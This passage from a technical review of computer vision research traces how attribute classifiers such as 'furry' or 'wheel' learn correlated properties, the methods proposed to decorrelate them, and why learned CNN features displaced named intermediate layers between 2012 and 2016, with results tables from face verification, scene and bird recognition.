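| Dolphin | Training | No | 1 | 3 | −1.06 | Not furry |
| Polar bear | Test | Yes | 1 | 7 | −0.82 | **Not furry** |
| Leather sofa | Test | No | 9 | 3 | 0.82 | **Furry** |

The boundary with the widest margin gives the score (4 × brownness + hair texture − 25) / 17. Colour gets four times the weight of texture because the two kinds of training animal are 8 points apart in colour but as little as 2 points apart in texture. The SVM classifies all four training pictures correctly, and probably would do the same for other pictures of brown bears and elephants. A rule that ignored colour and required a hair texture above 5 would classify all six pictures correctly, but the training labels give no reason to prefer it.

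Attribute classifiers are especially prone to learning the wrong property because several attributes can occupy the same pixels, whereas each pixel usually belongs to only one object. A brown object, for example, may also be round and shiny. Asking labellers to outline the attribute doesn't help much, since it is hard to say where "pointiness" begins and ends.

Training pictures also contain only a few of the 2ᵏ possible combinations of k yes-or-no attributes. The four training pictures above include two of the four possible combinations. The 64 attributes that Farhadi and colleagues used for everyday objects allow about 18 quintillion combinations, and their training collection had roughly 12,000 labelled objects. A classifier for whole objects can often rely on properties that occur together, because such properties largely define an object class, but an attribute classifier has to work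 on new classes, where the properties may be combined differently.

### Selecting features within one class

Farhadi and colleagues described this problem in 2009 with the example of a "wheel" classifier trained on cars, motorbikes, buses and trains. All the wheels in these pictures are surrounded by metal, so the classifier may learn "metallic" instead and then miss the wheels on a wooden carriage.

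Their remedy was to compare pictures within a single class. Cars with visible wheels and cars without them are both metallic, so metal cannot separate the two groups. The method has three steps:

1. For each class, it trains a logistic regression to separate pictures with wheels from pictures without them, using a penalty that sets most of the weights to zero.
2. It keeps the features whose weights are not zero.
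3. It pools the features selected for all the classes and uses only those to train one wheel classifier on pictures of every class.

The team tested the classifiers on 12 new classes, including carriages, centaurs and mugs, chosen because the attributes occurred in different combinations. The correlation between the true labels for "wheel" and "metallic" was 0.71 in the training collection but only 0.17 in the new one. When the classifiers used all the features, their predictions of these two attributes in the new pictures had a correlation of 0.56, so the classifiers had carried over much of the training pattern. Feature selection reduced this correlation to 0.28.

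Feature selection also helped with tasks that depend on an attribute's meaning. Accuracy in recognising new classes from lists of attributes rose from 25.2 to 32.5 per cent. When the system reported that an object lacked a typical attribute, it was right 68.2 per cent of the time, up from 54.8. Its reports of unexpected attributes were right 47.3 per cent of the time, up from 24.5. In one error, the system mistook a road bike's handlebars for horns.

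The method requires an attribute label for every picture, and each class needs enough pictures both with and without the attribute. That rules out Animals with Attributes, where the labels describe whole classes and every picture of a zebra counts as striped. It would not have helped with the furry animals above either, because there were no pictures of bears without fur for comparison. The classifier can still confuse two properties that also vary together within a class. Wang and Mori (2010), in *A Discriminative Latent Model of Object Classes and Attributes*, objected that the selection step was separate from the training of the final model and needed careful manual tuning.

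### Sharing features among related words

Jayaraman and colleagues instead used groups of attributes with related names. The bird image dataset CUB-200-2011 already sorted its attributes into 28 groups, such as belly colours and beak shapes. Attributes probably depend on similar features if they are in the same group and on different features if they are not.

Their system learns all the attributes together. Its weights form a table W, with a row for each feature and a column for each attribute, and training minimises

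L(W) + λ Σ_d Σ_g ‖w_dg‖

Here L(W) is the prediction error over all images and attributes, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. The vector w_dg contains the weights that the attributes in group g give to feature d, and ‖w_dg‖ is its length, as in Object Bank's penalty. This system groups the attributes that use one feature, whereas Object Bank grouped the features from one detector.

Suppose two attributes each give the same feature a weight of 1. In a shared group, those two weights have a length of √2, or about 1.41. The penalty, before multiplying by λ, depends on how the attributes are grouped:

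| Attributes that use the feature | Each attribute in its own group | All attributes in one group | Groups based on meaning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brown and red | 2 | 1.41 | 1.41 |
| Brown and furry | 2 | 1.41 | 2 |

If each attribute has its own group, the penalty is the sum of the absolute values of the weights, as in the standard lasso method. Putting all attributes in one group gives another standard method, which penalizes a feature less when several attributes share it, even if those attributes are unrelated. Groups based on meaning reduce the penalty only when related attributes share a feature. The classifier for "brown" therefore tends to use features that also help to detect red, and the one for "furry" tends to use features that help with other textures. A classifier can still use other features if they reduce the error enough.

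The formula has no extra penalty for two groups that use the same feature, although Jayaraman and colleagues described the method as competition between groups for features. The penalty for "brown" and "furry" is 2 whether they use one feature or two different ones. Both parts of the formula are sums over separate groups, so for a given λ, removing the texture attributes would not change the colour classifiers. The method separates "brown" from "furry" only indirectly, by encouraging each to share features with the rest of its group.

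### Tests on unfamiliar combinations

The team used the bird collection, Animals with Attributes, and Farhadi and colleagues' object collection with 25 of its attributes. They trained on 60 per cent of the images from some classes, which they called "seen", and tested on three sets. One contained the remaining images of the seen classes, and another contained only unseen classes. The third, called "hard-seen", contained images that contradict the usual attribute label for their class, such as an albino elephant when elephants are labelled "grey", or a cat with hidden ears when cats are labelled "ear". Some of these contradictions may have been labelling mistakes.

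The table gives mean average precision, multiplied by 100. "Standard" means a separate logistic regression for each attribute, and "within-class" means Farhadi and colleagues' selection method. Only scores in the same row are comparable, because average precision depends on how common an attribute is in the test set.

| Test images | Standard | Within-class | Lasso | All in one group | Groups based on meaning |
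|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Birds, unseen | 18.4 | 19.1 | 17.8 | 17.8 | **21.1** |
| Birds, hard-seen | 27.1 | 27.6 | 25.5 | 25.5 | **29.6** |
| Birds, all seen | 23.7 | 24.1 | 22.2 | 22.2 | **26.5** |
| Animals, unseen | 53.7 | – | 52.7 | 53.8 | **55.0** |
| Animals, all seen | **66.9** | – | 61.8 | 60.2 | 64.8 |
| Objects, unseen | 27.3 | 27.3 | 27.1 | 26.0 | **29.9** |
| Objects, hard-seen | 28.5 | 27.8 | 29.3 | 29.3 | **33.2** |
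| Objects, all seen | **37.7** | 36.0 | 31.8 | 25.6 | 30.2 |

The object results are the best evidence that the method reduced the classifiers' reliance on correlated properties. Groups based on meaning did best on the unseen and hard-seen images but worse than standard training on ordinary images of the seen classes, where the training correlations still held. The team called such losses "mild", but this one was 7.5 points. The bird results are harder to interpret because the grouped method did best on all three tests, so it may just have produced better classifiers, for example by letting rare belly colours benefit from the training pictures for common ones.

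Some cases fit the team's explanation. The standard classifier labeled New York's wedge-shaped Flatiron Building "3D boxy", presumably because most buildings in city scenes are boxy. The grouped classifier did not make this mistake. The grouped method did worse on blurred images and small objects. In one low-resolution picture, it missed feathers that the standard classifier found, probably by relying on other signs of a bird.

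Jayaraman and colleagues also tested zero-shot recognition, which means recognising new classes from lists of attributes alone. Compared with standard training, the grouped method raised accuracy from 9.7 to 10.7 per cent on 100 bird species and from 26.3 to 30.6 per cent on ten kinds of animal. On 12 kinds of object it lowered accuracy slightly, from 20.1 to 19.4 per cent, although it predicted those classes' attributes better. They suggested that 25 attributes were too few for this task.

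### Looking at where the evidence came from

A classifier for "brown wing" should depend mainly on the wing. Jayaraman and colleagues could check this on the birds because they had computed each feature at one of the labelled body parts. For part p, they calculated

l_p = Σ |xᵢwᵢ|

where the sum covers the features from that part, xᵢ is a feature's value in the picture and wᵢ is its weight for the attribute. In the "brown wing" example, the standard classifier relied mostly on the head and the grouped classifier almost entirely on the wing.

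The team showed examples like this for five attributes but did not report how often each method used the right part. Taking the absolute value also treats evidence against an attribute the same as evidence for it. The test can show that a classifier used the wing, but not that it used the wing's colour, since a classifier for "striped wing" would use the same region.

### Held-out accuracy and meaning

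Researchers usually test a classifier on held-out images, which resemble the training images but were not used in training. High accuracy on these images shows that the classifier has not merely memorised its training images, and that its score predicts the label on images with the same mix of properties. It cannot show which property the classifier detects, because "brown" predicts "furry" just as well in the new images as in the old ones. Choosing an object classifier by its accuracy on seen classes would have favoured standard training, which did worse on unseen classes.

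The supplement to *Decorrelating Semantic Visual Attributes by Resisting the Urge to Share* tested this by varying the penalty strength λ for the birds. Accuracy on the hard-seen images was a good guide to accuracy on unseen species, but accuracy on ordinary held-out images was a poor one. The λ that worked best on hard-seen images gave a mean average precision of 22.4 on unseen species, compared with 21.5 for the λ chosen on ordinary images. A researcher can therefore use unusual pictures of known classes to better estimate accuracy on unseen classes, without collecting any new ones.

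New classes do not guarantee a strict test either. If every new vehicle also has metal around its wheels, a classifier that detects metal will still appear to detect wheels. The polar bear and the sofa would reveal a classifier that had learned "brown" but not one that had learned "animal". Such a test can rule out a substitute property only if some of its pictures show either the substitute or the named property without the other. Farhadi and colleagues recommended tasks that a system can do well only if it has learned the right concept, such as locating an attribute without having been trained to locate it. Researchers later tested concept bottleneck models for the same fault.

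### Using correlations to improve accuracy

Other researchers used correlations between attributes deliberately. Wang and Mori pointed out that people can tell that a bird has eyes even when the eyes are tiny in the photograph, most likely because they recognise it as a bird. They measured how strongly each pair of the 64 attributes from Farhadi and colleagues depended on each other in the training labels, linked the most strongly related attributes in a network, and had the model choose an object's class and attributes together. Compared with an ordinary SVM, the model raised accuracy in naming objects from 58.8 to 62.2 per cent on the original 20 classes and from 74.4 to 78.7 per cent on the 12 newer ones. Both tests used the same classes as training, so the correlations still held. The model also had separate attribute classifiers for each class, which may account for part of the gain.

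Correlations between attributes also helped face search. *Image Ranking and Retrieval based on Multi-Attribute Queries* (Siddiquie, Davis and Feris, 2011) described a system that answered a query for one attribute by also using the scores for the others. It learned correlations such as that beards are rare on children and grey hair is common among older people. On nearly 10,000 labelled photographs from Labeled Faces in the Wild, it improved a standard measure of the top ten results by 8 to 9 per cent over the next best method. *Learning Hypergraph-regularized Attribute Predictors* (Huang, Elhoseiny and colleagues, 2015) represented the relations between attributes as a hypergraph, a network in which one link can join many points, and trained all the attribute classifiers jointly.

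Chen, Gallagher and Girod, in *Describing Clothing by Semantic Attributes*, kept the correlations in a separate step. Their system first ran an independent classifier for each of 26 attributes and then adjusted the answers to suit one another. For two attributes A₁ and A₂ with image features F₁ and F₂, it looks for the most probable combination using

P(A₁, A₂ | F₁, F₂) ∝ [P(A₁ | F₁) / P(A₁)] · [P(A₂ | F₂) / P(A₂)] · P(A₁, A₂)

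The first two factors compare each classifier's probability with how common the attribute is. The last factor is the share of training pictures with that combination. In an invented example, half the people in the training pictures are men and a fifth of the people wear dresses. For a new picture, the classifiers give a probability of 95 per cent that it shows a man and 90 per cent that it shows a dress.

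| Combination | Share of training pictures | Product | Final probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Man in a dress | 0.2% | 0.017 | 7% |
| Man not in a dress | 49.8% | 0.118 | **52%** |
| Woman in a dress | 19.8% | 0.089 | 39% |
| Woman not in a dress | 30.2% | 0.004 | 2% |

The system concludes that the man is not wearing a dress, although both classifiers were confident. This step corrected an error in one of the team's examples, where the classifiers had mistaken a man's suit for a dress. The adjustment improved predictions for 19 of the 26 attributes and made the others only slightly worse. But the system would probably make the same change to a picture of a man who really was wearing a dress.

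Whether to use correlations therefore depends on what the scores are for. Correlations are useful evidence when new pictures resemble the training ones and the aim is to get as many labels right as possible, especially if the images are blurred. If users want to find unusual combinations, describe unfamiliar objects or correct one attribute at a time, each score should depend only on its own property. Adjusting for correlations in a separate step allows both uses, because a user can still look at the original dress score. If a single "furry" classifier has mixed colour with texture, the user has no separate texture score to look at.

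*Learning Discriminative Latent Attributes for Zero-Shot Classification* proposed learning combinations of attributes. Since "furry" often occurs with black or white, its method can learn "furry and black" and "furry and white", each of which varies less in appearance than "furry" alone. These combinations may help to recognise classes, but they leave the user without a single score for "furry".

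### Treating each class as a domain

In *Learning Attributes Equals Multi-Source Domain Generalization* (2016), Gan and colleagues connected the problem to the more general one of *domain generalisation*, which means training a system on data from several sources, called domains, so that it works on a source it has never seen. A common example is photographs from different cameras. Gan and colleagues treated each object class as a domain, so a good "furry" detector should still work on a class missing from the training set. They credited only Farhadi and colleagues with having explicitly modelled this kind of generalisation before.

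This made existing methods available for attributes. One of them, domain-invariant component analysis, transforms the features so that the training domains differ less. If the training set included brown bears and polar bears, for example, this could reduce the influence of colour, which differs between them, and keep the hair texture they share. Unlike within-class selection, the method doesn't require furry and hairless examples of the same animal.

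But the transformation must not make the classes too similar. If all bears are furry and no elephants are, removing every difference between bears and elephants would also remove the information about fur. The method also needs classes that break the correlation between colour and fur. If the only classes were brown bears, otters, elephants and dolphins, nothing in the training data would lead either the method or the SVM to use texture rather than colour.

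Looking for features that work across all classes assumes that an attribute looks similar in each of them. Chen, Jayaraman and colleagues questioned this assumption in *Divide, Share, and Conquer*, noting that a fluffy dog does not look much like a fluffy towel. One classifier for both may learn only the little they have in common. Chen and colleagues proposed a separate "fluffy" classifier for each kind of object, using correlations between attributes and classes to make up for missing training pictures.

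## Why learned features replaced named intermediates, 2012–2016

Better training could make a "furry" classifier depend less on colour, but its input was still a set of hand-designed measurements. From 2012, convolutional neural networks replaced these measurements with features learned from images. Within a few years, most researchers whose main goal was accuracy had stopped using named intermediates.

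Three changes came together: networks learned their low-level features from data, the layers between the pixels and the answer had no named outputs, and training adjusted all the layers jointly. Some systems of the period made only one or two of these changes, and their results help show how much each contributed.

### The ImageNet network and its borrowed features

In 2012 a CNN built by Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Geoffrey Hinton won the ImageNet competition, in which systems sort photographs into 1,000 categories. A single network chose the wrong category for 40.7 per cent of the validation photographs, and averaging the predictions of seven reduced this to 36.7 per cent. The image passes through five layers of learned filters and then three "fully connected" layers, in which every unit receives input from every unit in the layer below. The last layer gives one score per category,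 and the two layers before it each produce 4,096 numbers that have no names.

The network learned about 60 million weights from 1.2 million labelled pictures. Most vision tasks had far fewer pictures, so Donahue, Jia and colleagues (2013), in *DeCAF*, tested whether its features were useful for other tasks. They trained their own copy on ImageNet, froze the weights, and described each new image by the numbers from one of the last unnamed layers. A linear classifier then learned the new task from these descriptors. The paper placed this method in a "concept-bank paradigm" alongside classemes and Object Bank, because all three train on one large set of categories and reuse the results elsewhere. DeCAF differs from the other two because it takes its descriptor from below the layer of named categories.

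On a collection of 397 kinds of scene, CNN features learned from ImageNet reached 40.9 per cent accuracy, compared with 38.0 for a system that combined many hand-designed features. On the Caltech-UCSD bird collection, an existing system found each bird's parts, described them with hand-designed features and identified the species with 51.0 per cent accuracy. Donahue and colleagues kept its part predictions, replaced the descriptors with CNN features, and reached 65.0 per cent. This comparison is more informative than the scene one because only the descriptors changed, so the 14-point gain came from the features. The gain may partly reflect additional training data, since ImageNet also contains many photographs of birds.

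The same network with random weights did about as well as traditional hand-designed features. Its layered structure was useful even without training, and the rest of its advantage came from training.

In *CNN Features off-the-shelf* (2014), Razavian, Azizpour and colleagues applied the same method to more tasks, using another ImageNet network, OverFeat. On the 67 indoor places of MIT Indoor, where Object Bank had scored 37.6 per cent, the CNN features scored 58.4. Adding cropped and rotated copies of the training pictures raised this to 69.0. Two systems without a CNN had already overtaken Object Bank on this test, scoring 60.8 and 64.0 per cent with intermediates that had no names. But they were much less convenient than the CNN features, because one needed more than 200,000 numbers per image and the other took weeks to train.

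*Factors of Transferability for a Generic ConvNet Representation* (Azizpour, Razavian and colleagues, 2014), a follow-up by the same group, compared CNN features with the best other systems on 17 tasks. The table gives results for six of them, using the standard measure for each dataset.

| Task | Best system without a CNN | CNN features, standard settings | CNN features, settings chosen for the task |
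|---|---|---|---|
| 67 indoor places | 68.5 | 64.9 | 71.3 |
| 397 scenes | 37.5 | 49.6 | 56.0 |
| 200 bird species | 62.7 | 62.8 | 67.1 |
| Cat and dog breeds | 59.2 | 78.5 | 88.1 |
| Object attributes | 90.2 | 90.6 | 91.5 |
| Person attributes | 69.1 | 73.8 | 74.6 |

CNN features won on 16 of the 17 tasks, with settings such as the network's depth and the choice of layer adapted to each. The exception was searching for photographs of particular Oxford buildings. Some of the margins were small, and the best indoor-scene system without a CNN was already 31 points ahead of Object Bank. But each rival in the second column was a separate design, while the CNN results all came from the same short procedure, so a research group could download one network and match or beat years of work on specialised features.

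The last two rows concern attributes. On Farhadi and colleagues' object dataset, Razavian and colleagues list Farhadi's 2009 classifiers at 73.0 and CNN features at 91.5, where guessing would score 50. This gap overstates the improvement from CNNs, because a 2010 system without one had already reached about 90. For people's attributes, such as "wears a hat" or "has long hair", the rival systems needed labelled body parts for training, while the CNN needed only a box around the person. Learned features therefore helped named outputs as well as unnamed ones. Researchers could have adopted them without giving up attributes, even in a strict bottleneck, by training attribute classifiers on CNN features.

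### What overtook attributes on faces

In 2020, Koh and colleagues wrote that end-to-end neural networks had overtaken early concept bottleneck models, such as the 2009 face verifier, in accuracy. This claim can be checked against the results on Labeled Faces in the Wild.

The 2009 combination of attributes and similes had reached 85.29 per cent. By 2011, at least three published systems scored between 88.0 and 90.6 per cent, and none of them trained its features and its final decision together. In 2012, Peter Belhumeur, a member of the original team, and Berg published *Tom-vs-Pete Classifiers and Identity-Preserving Alignment for Face Verification*, which kept the two-step design but dropped the names. They objected that a list of attributes can include only those that researchers can think of and labellers can apply consistently.

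They instead trained each classifier to tell just two people apart. One might separate Tom from Pete using SIFT features from the region around the eyes. The difference it detects is not given a name, but its score may still help to distinguish two people it was not trained on. The team had 20,639 photographs of 120 people, none of whom appear in the benchmark. With 7,140 possible pairs and 11 facial regions, they could train 78,540 classifiers. The system used 5,000 of them, chosen to work well together on many different pairs.

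The second step was almost the same as in 2009, with a final SVM comparing the two faces' scores. Accuracy was 93.10 per cent, compared with 85.33 per cent for the same low-level features without the classifiers and 88.05 per cent when random projections replaced the classifiers. Unnamed intermediates therefore added nearly eight points, even with hand-designed features and without joint training. About five of those points came from learning to separate people, and random projections account for the rest.

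When Berg and Belhumeur also added the attribute scores that Columbia had published, accuracy rose to 93.30 per cent. The gain of about 12 pairs out of 6,000 is well within the variation between test groups. By 2012, the named scores added almost nothing to the unnamed ones, whereas adding attributes to similes in 2009 had raised accuracy by 1.15 percentage points.

The next advance also came without a neural network. Local binary patterns (LBP) describe texture by recording which of a pixel's neighbours are brighter than it is. *Blessing of Dimensionality* (Chen and colleagues, 2013) used this one hand-designed feature to describe a face with 100,000 numbers, compressed them, and reached 95.17 per cent accuracy. Another 2013 system took a statistical model of how faces vary, trained on nearly 100,000 photographs of other people, and adapted it to reach 96.33 per cent.

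Taigman, Yang and colleagues (2014), in *DeepFace*, then trained a nine-layer network on 4.4 million Facebook photographs of 4,030 people. The system first fitted a three-dimensional model to each face and used it to turn the face towards the camera. The network learned to identify which of the 4,030 people each photograph showed. After training, the team removed the last layer, which had one output per person, and described new faces using the layer below it, whose outputs had no names. A combination of several such networks reached 97.35 per cent accuracy. Sun, Wang and Tang (2014), in *Deep Learning Face Representation from Predicting 10,000 Classes*, took a similar approach with DeepID and reached 97.45 per cent.

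| System | Year | What the final classifier received | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attributes and similes | 2009 | 65 named scores and 2,880 similes | 85.29% |
| Tom-vs-Pete | 2012 | 5,000 unnamed classifier scores | 93.10% |
| High-dimensional LBP | 2013 | Compressed hand-designed features | 95.17% |
| DeepFace | 2014 | Unnamed network layers | 97.35% |
| DeepID | 2014 | Unnamed network layers | 97.45% |
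| People, face only | 2009 | The cropped photographs | 97.53% |

In 2014, neural networks still shared the top of the ranking with another kind of model. *Surpassing Human-Level Face Verification Performance on LFW with GaussianFace* (2014) reported 98.52 per cent accuracy with a Gaussian process, a statistical model that compares new examples with stored ones.

The 2020 account is therefore right that neural networks ended up ahead of the 2009 system, but it leaves out most of what happened in between. Systems with hand-designed features had already gained ten points when DeepFace appeared. Much of DeepFace's accuracy also came from its alignment step. Taigman and colleagues got 91.4 per cent using that alignment and a simple classifier on hand-designed LBP features, about six points above the 2009 result. They got 87.9 per cent using the network without alignment.

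DeepFace's best single system was also not end-to-end. Its network learned to identify people, and an SVM trained separately on the finished features then compared pairs of faces, with 97.00 per cent accuracy. The team also trained a network to classify two faces directly as "same" or "different", which reached 96.17 per cent. This was not a full test of end-to-end training, because the team adjusted only the top two layers to prevent overfitting. Even then, it had to collect pictures of another 100,000 people. DeepID's successor, described in *Deep Learning Face Representation by Joint Identification-Verification* (2014), also kept separate stages. Networks applied to 25 patches of the face produce 4,000 numbers, a standard method compresses them, and a separate statistical model classifies the pair as the same person or different people.

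### How much joint training added

DeCAF and DeepFace used joint training, but for a different task from the final one. All layers of the ImageNet network were trained together to recognise 1,000 categories, then kept fixed while a classifier was trained on birds. To measure what joint training for the final task adds, Azizpour and colleagues continued training the whole network on the new task, a step called *fine-tuning*. Accuracy rose from 65.9 to 66.3 per cent on indoor places, from 62.9 to 66.4 on birds and from 90.4 to 91.4 on flowers.

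Fine-tuning helped more on other tasks. Razavian and colleagues cite an object detector whose mean average precision rose from 46.2 to 53.1. Branson and colleagues' bird identifier, which had a named layer, gained nearly 15 points from joint training, perhaps partly because its detectors came to match their names less closely. The ImageNet layer had no names to match, and it was already useful for identifying birds before fine-tuning.

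### Whether a named layer must lose information

Several general arguments suggest that named intermediates were bound to lose. The most mathematical one uses *mutual information*, which measures how much knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another:

I(Y; C) = H(Y) − H(Y | C)

Here Y is the label, C is the list of attribute scores, H(Y) is the entropy of the label, and H(Y | C) is the average entropy that remains once the scores are known. In a strict bottleneck, C = g(X) depends only on the image X. The *data-processing inequality* then states that

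I(Y; C) ≤ I(Y; X)

Processing an image cannot add information about its label. Suppose a collection contains equal numbers of cats and dogs, so the label has 1 bit of entropy, and both animals have identical values for every attribute on the list. A photograph may be enough to determine the label, but even correct attribute values leave the full bit of uncertainty, and no decision step that uses only those values can reduce it.

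The inequality holds for any layer computed from the image, named or not, so the 4,096 unnamed numbers in DeCAF cannot add information either. It counts against names only if a named layer discards more of the relevant information, which depends on the particular vocabulary and detectors. Using true attribute labels, Farhadi and colleagues still misclassified a quarter of objects, while the true object names in Object Bank's vocabulary were enough to identify every sport.

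The inequality also describes an ideal classifier. Real classifiers learn from limited data and often do better when an earlier stage has put the information into a convenient form. The Tom-vs-Pete scores contained no information about a face that was missing from the SIFT features used to compute them, yet using the scores raised accuracy by nearly eight points. The Tom-vs-Pete classifiers had learned from other photographs which differences indicate identity, and the final SVM could not have learned this from its own training pairs.

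Azizpour and colleagues found that they could compress the 4,096 numbers to 500 or fewer without losing accuracy, and that many tasks worked reasonably well with between 5 and 50. A list of 64 named attributes is not short by that standard. Its length matters less than whether its attributes separate the classes and whether the detectors measure them reliably.

### Whether errors must compound

A second argument concerns mistakes. If each of ten attributes is right 90 per cent of the time and their errors are independent, all ten are right only

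0.9¹⁰ ≈ 0.35

or 35 per cent of the time. This sounds fatal for a system that relies on all ten. However, the consequences depend on how the classes differ. Suppose the decision step picks the class whose attribute list agrees best with the predictions, and breaks ties at random.

| Competing classes | Chance of the right answer |
|---|---|
| One, which differs in all ten attributes | 99.9% |
| One, which differs in three attributes | 97.2% |
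| One, which differs in one attribute | 90% |
| Ten, each of which differs in a different single attribute | 35% |

In the first row, the right class loses only if at least half the predictions are wrong. In the last row, any mistake makes some other class a better match. Telling zebras from dolphins resembles the first row, while telling closely related bird species apart is closer to the last. This sensitivity to mistakes is one reason strict attribute matching did so badly when Branson and colleagues tried it with real users' answers.

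It is also doubtful that the errors are independent, as it was for the video concept detectors. If predictions tend to fail together, the chance that all ten are right is above 35 per cent, but correct predictions are also less likely to make up for wrong ones, so the 99.9 per cent figure is too high.

Unnamed scores contain errors too. Each Tom-vs-Pete classifier was unreliable on strangers' faces, but 5,000 of them together worked well because a trained decision step learned how much weight to give each one. Systems with named scores could do the same, as the 2009 face verifier did. Compounding errors are a stronger reason to avoid rigid matching and to include attributes that compensate for each other's errors than to avoid names.

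### Labels and words

The argument from labelling effort is stronger, though the effort depends on whether individual images or whole classes are labelled. CUB-200-2011 has 312 attribute labels for each of its 11,788 photographs, nearly 3.7 million in all, while species recognition needs only one label per photograph. Labelling whole classes takes far less work. Animals with Attributes needs only 4,250 judgements, one for each combination of animal class and attribute, but these labels ignore differences between pictures of the same kind of animal.

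Learned features also needed many labels. People had labelled all 1.2 million ImageNet pictures by hand, and DeepFace used 4.4 million faces labelled by identity. When Taigman and colleagues used only a tenth of those photographs, the network's error rate at recognising the same people rose from 8.7 to 20.7 per cent. But the labelling didn't have to be repeated for each new task, because Donahue and colleagues released their trained weights and other groups could start from the same features for birds, rooms or shoes. Attribute labels are harder to reuse, since labels for beak shape don't help someone building a search engine for shoes.

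Berg and Belhumeur emphasised the limits of vocabulary. Each new attribute needs its own word and labels, whereas adding one person to a set of 120 creates 120 new pairs and, across 11 regions, 1,320 new classifiers. Their results support this argument for faces, since the unnamed scores did much better than the attributes, and combining the two helped little. PiCoDes had likewise beaten classemes with codes of the same length by choosing its groups of categories freely. Both comparisons show that researchers could generate useful distinctions much faster than they could name them, but neither shows that the missing properties could never be named.

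### The names in the network's last layer

ImageNet networks learned their features by training on named categories, so named and learned features are not sharply distinct. The last layer of these networks has one score for each of 1,000 category names, which makes it a kind of classeme descriptor. Researchers could compare this named layer with the unnamed layers below it in the same network.

Azizpour and colleagues found that the best layer depended on how close the new task was to ImageNet. The named layer worked best for PASCAL VOC, a collection of everyday objects whose categories also appear in ImageNet. The unnamed layer just below it worked best for indoor places and object attributes, and the layer below that for most other tasks. They still called the named layer's 1,000 class scores "surprisingly effective" for nearly all the tasks. The position of the best layer also varied between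 networks. With OverFeat, Razavian and colleagues found that accuracy on PASCAL VOC stopped improving before the last two layers.

A named layer could compete when its names suited the task. In their final results, Azizpour and colleagues used the named layer for four of the 17 tasks: PASCAL VOC, two scene collections and a set of scene attributes. For the three scene tasks, they used a network trained on named places as well as objects.

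Dixit, Li and Vasconcelos (2019), in *Semantic Fisher Scores for Task Transfer*, found that the form of the scores mattered too. Their system used a CNN to revive the idea of the semantic multinomial, which Vasconcelos had helped to develop in 2007. It applied an ImageNet network to overlapping patches of a scene and described each patch by its 1,000 object scores. A *Fisher vector* then summarised the patches by recording how they differed on average from typical ones. The table shows accuracy on MIT Indoor with different inputs to the Fisher vector.

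| What described each patch | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| SIFT | 60.0% |
| Last layer of learned filters | 61.4% |
| Unnamed layer below the class scores | 65.1% |
| Named class scores | **68.5%** |
| The same scores converted to probabilities | 55.3% |

The named scores gave the best result and, after conversion to probabilities, the worst. The network makes this conversion with the *softmax* function:

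π_k = e^(ν_k) / Σⱼ e^(νⱼ)

where ν_k is the score for category k and π_k is its probability. In an invented example with three categories, a patch scores 9 for "bed", 4 for "quilt" and 1 for "lizard". The probabilities are about 0.993, 0.007 and 0.0003. The raw scores show that a quilt is much more plausible than a lizard, which is useful for recognising a bedroom. In the probabilities, both are so close to zero that the difference almost disappears. Taking logarithms restores it, and Dixit and colleagues found that log-probabilities scored 67.7 per cent.

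This is good evidence that a layer of named outputs can be at least as accurate as an unnamed one. The system beat a network trained directly on a large collection of scenes. But it was not easy to interpret, because the team compressed the 1,000 scores into 500 mixtures before encoding the patches. The final classifier therefore had no separate entry for "bed" that a person could correct.

Researchers still used human categories for training labels but no longer required the layer they reused to match those categories. Torresani and colleagues had earlier taken a similar approach with classemes.

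### Attributes inside networks

Some nameable properties appeared in a network's learned features even though the network had never received labels for them. For example, Donahue and colleagues drew a two-dimensional map of their network's features and found indoor and outdoor pictures in separate regions.

*Deeply learned face representations are sparse, selective, and robust* (2014) tested individual units in a later version of DeepID, which was trained on people's identities. For each attribute, the team chose the unit whose value best separated faces with the attribute from faces without it. They tested these units on people the network had never seen and weighted both groups equally, so guessing would give 50 per cent accuracy. For some attributes, one unit reached about 97 per cent. Single entries of a hand-designed LBP descriptor were not this selective.

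Gender and beards help distinguish people, so we would expect some units in a network trained to recognise people to match these words. The 97 per cent applies to the best cases, and many units may match no word at all. The result also doesn't make the network a bottleneck, because other units may carry the same information. Overwriting the unit that detects beards therefore might not change the decision.

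### Attributes as outputs and as training aids

Researchers also continued to predict attributes as final outputs. For attributes of people, the plain CNN features of Razavian and colleagues reached a mean average precision of 73.0. PANDA, by Zhang, Paluri and colleagues, reached 79.0 with a network adapted to the task and to people's poses. *Face Attribute Prediction Using Off-the-Shelf CNN Features* (2016) predicted attributes of faces using features from networks trained for other purposes.

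*Attributes for Improved Attributes* (2016) trained one network to predict many face attributes. All the attributes shared its lower layers, and related ones also shared higher layers, much as Jayaraman and colleagues had encouraged related attributes to share hand-designed features. A small extra network then revised each score using the others. This used correlations between attributes to improve accuracy, with the same risk for unusual faces that earlier methods had for unusual clothes. These systems output the named scores without using them for any later decision.

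Others used attributes only during training, as privileged information. *Learning to Transfer Privileged Information* (2014) tested this on ten kinds of animal, with 100 training pictures of each. The image features were bags of visual words, and the privileged data were scores for 85 attributes. The method that worked best first trains an SVM on the attribute scores to identify which training pictures are easy or hard to classify. It then trains a second SVM on the image features alone, requiring a wide margin for the easy pictures and allowing a narrower one for the hard pictures.

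The attributes generally improved the classification of pairs of animals. However, the 85 attribute scores were themselves predicted from the pictures, and an SVM trained directly on them was consistently more accurate than one trained on the image features that the scores were meant to assist.

*Mind the Nuisance* (2014) compared attributes with DeCAF features, which come from a CNN, as extra information available only during training. Both significantly improved an ordinary SVM that had only hand-designed features at test time. With a Gaussian process classifier, there was clear evidence that DeCAF features helped, but not that attributes did. This suggests that CNN features could replace attributes even as a training aid, at least when the classifier used hand-designed features.

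A harder test of attributes is whether they help a classifier that already has CNN features. *Adaptive SVM+* (2017) raised this question about privileged information in general and argued that such information remains useful where labelled images are scarce and no suitable pretrained network exists, as with some medical data. *Attribute Adaptive Margin Softmax Loss using Privileged Information* (Iranmanesh, Dabouei and Nasrabadi, 2020) used attributes to set how far apart a deep network must place different people during training. On five datasets, this outperformed earlier methods at recognising faces and at finding the same person in different camera views.

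## Deep networks with an explicit semantic layer, 2014–2019

By 2014, predicted attributes had mostly become final outputs or training aids. But some researchers put named predictions back in the middle of the system, with a deep network on one or both sides. The first of them worked on captioning, where names were obviously useful because captions are made of words.

### Captions built from detected words

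Fang, Gupta and colleagues (2014), in *From Captions to Visual Concepts and Back*, trained detectors for 1,000 words that are common in captions, including verbs and adjectives as well as nouns. A caption does not show which part of the picture a word describes. They therefore used multiple instance learning, which treats a picture as a collection of regions and assumes that at least one of them shows the word. If pᵣ is the probability that region r shows it, the probability for the whole picture is

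p = 1 − Πᵣ (1 − pᵣ)

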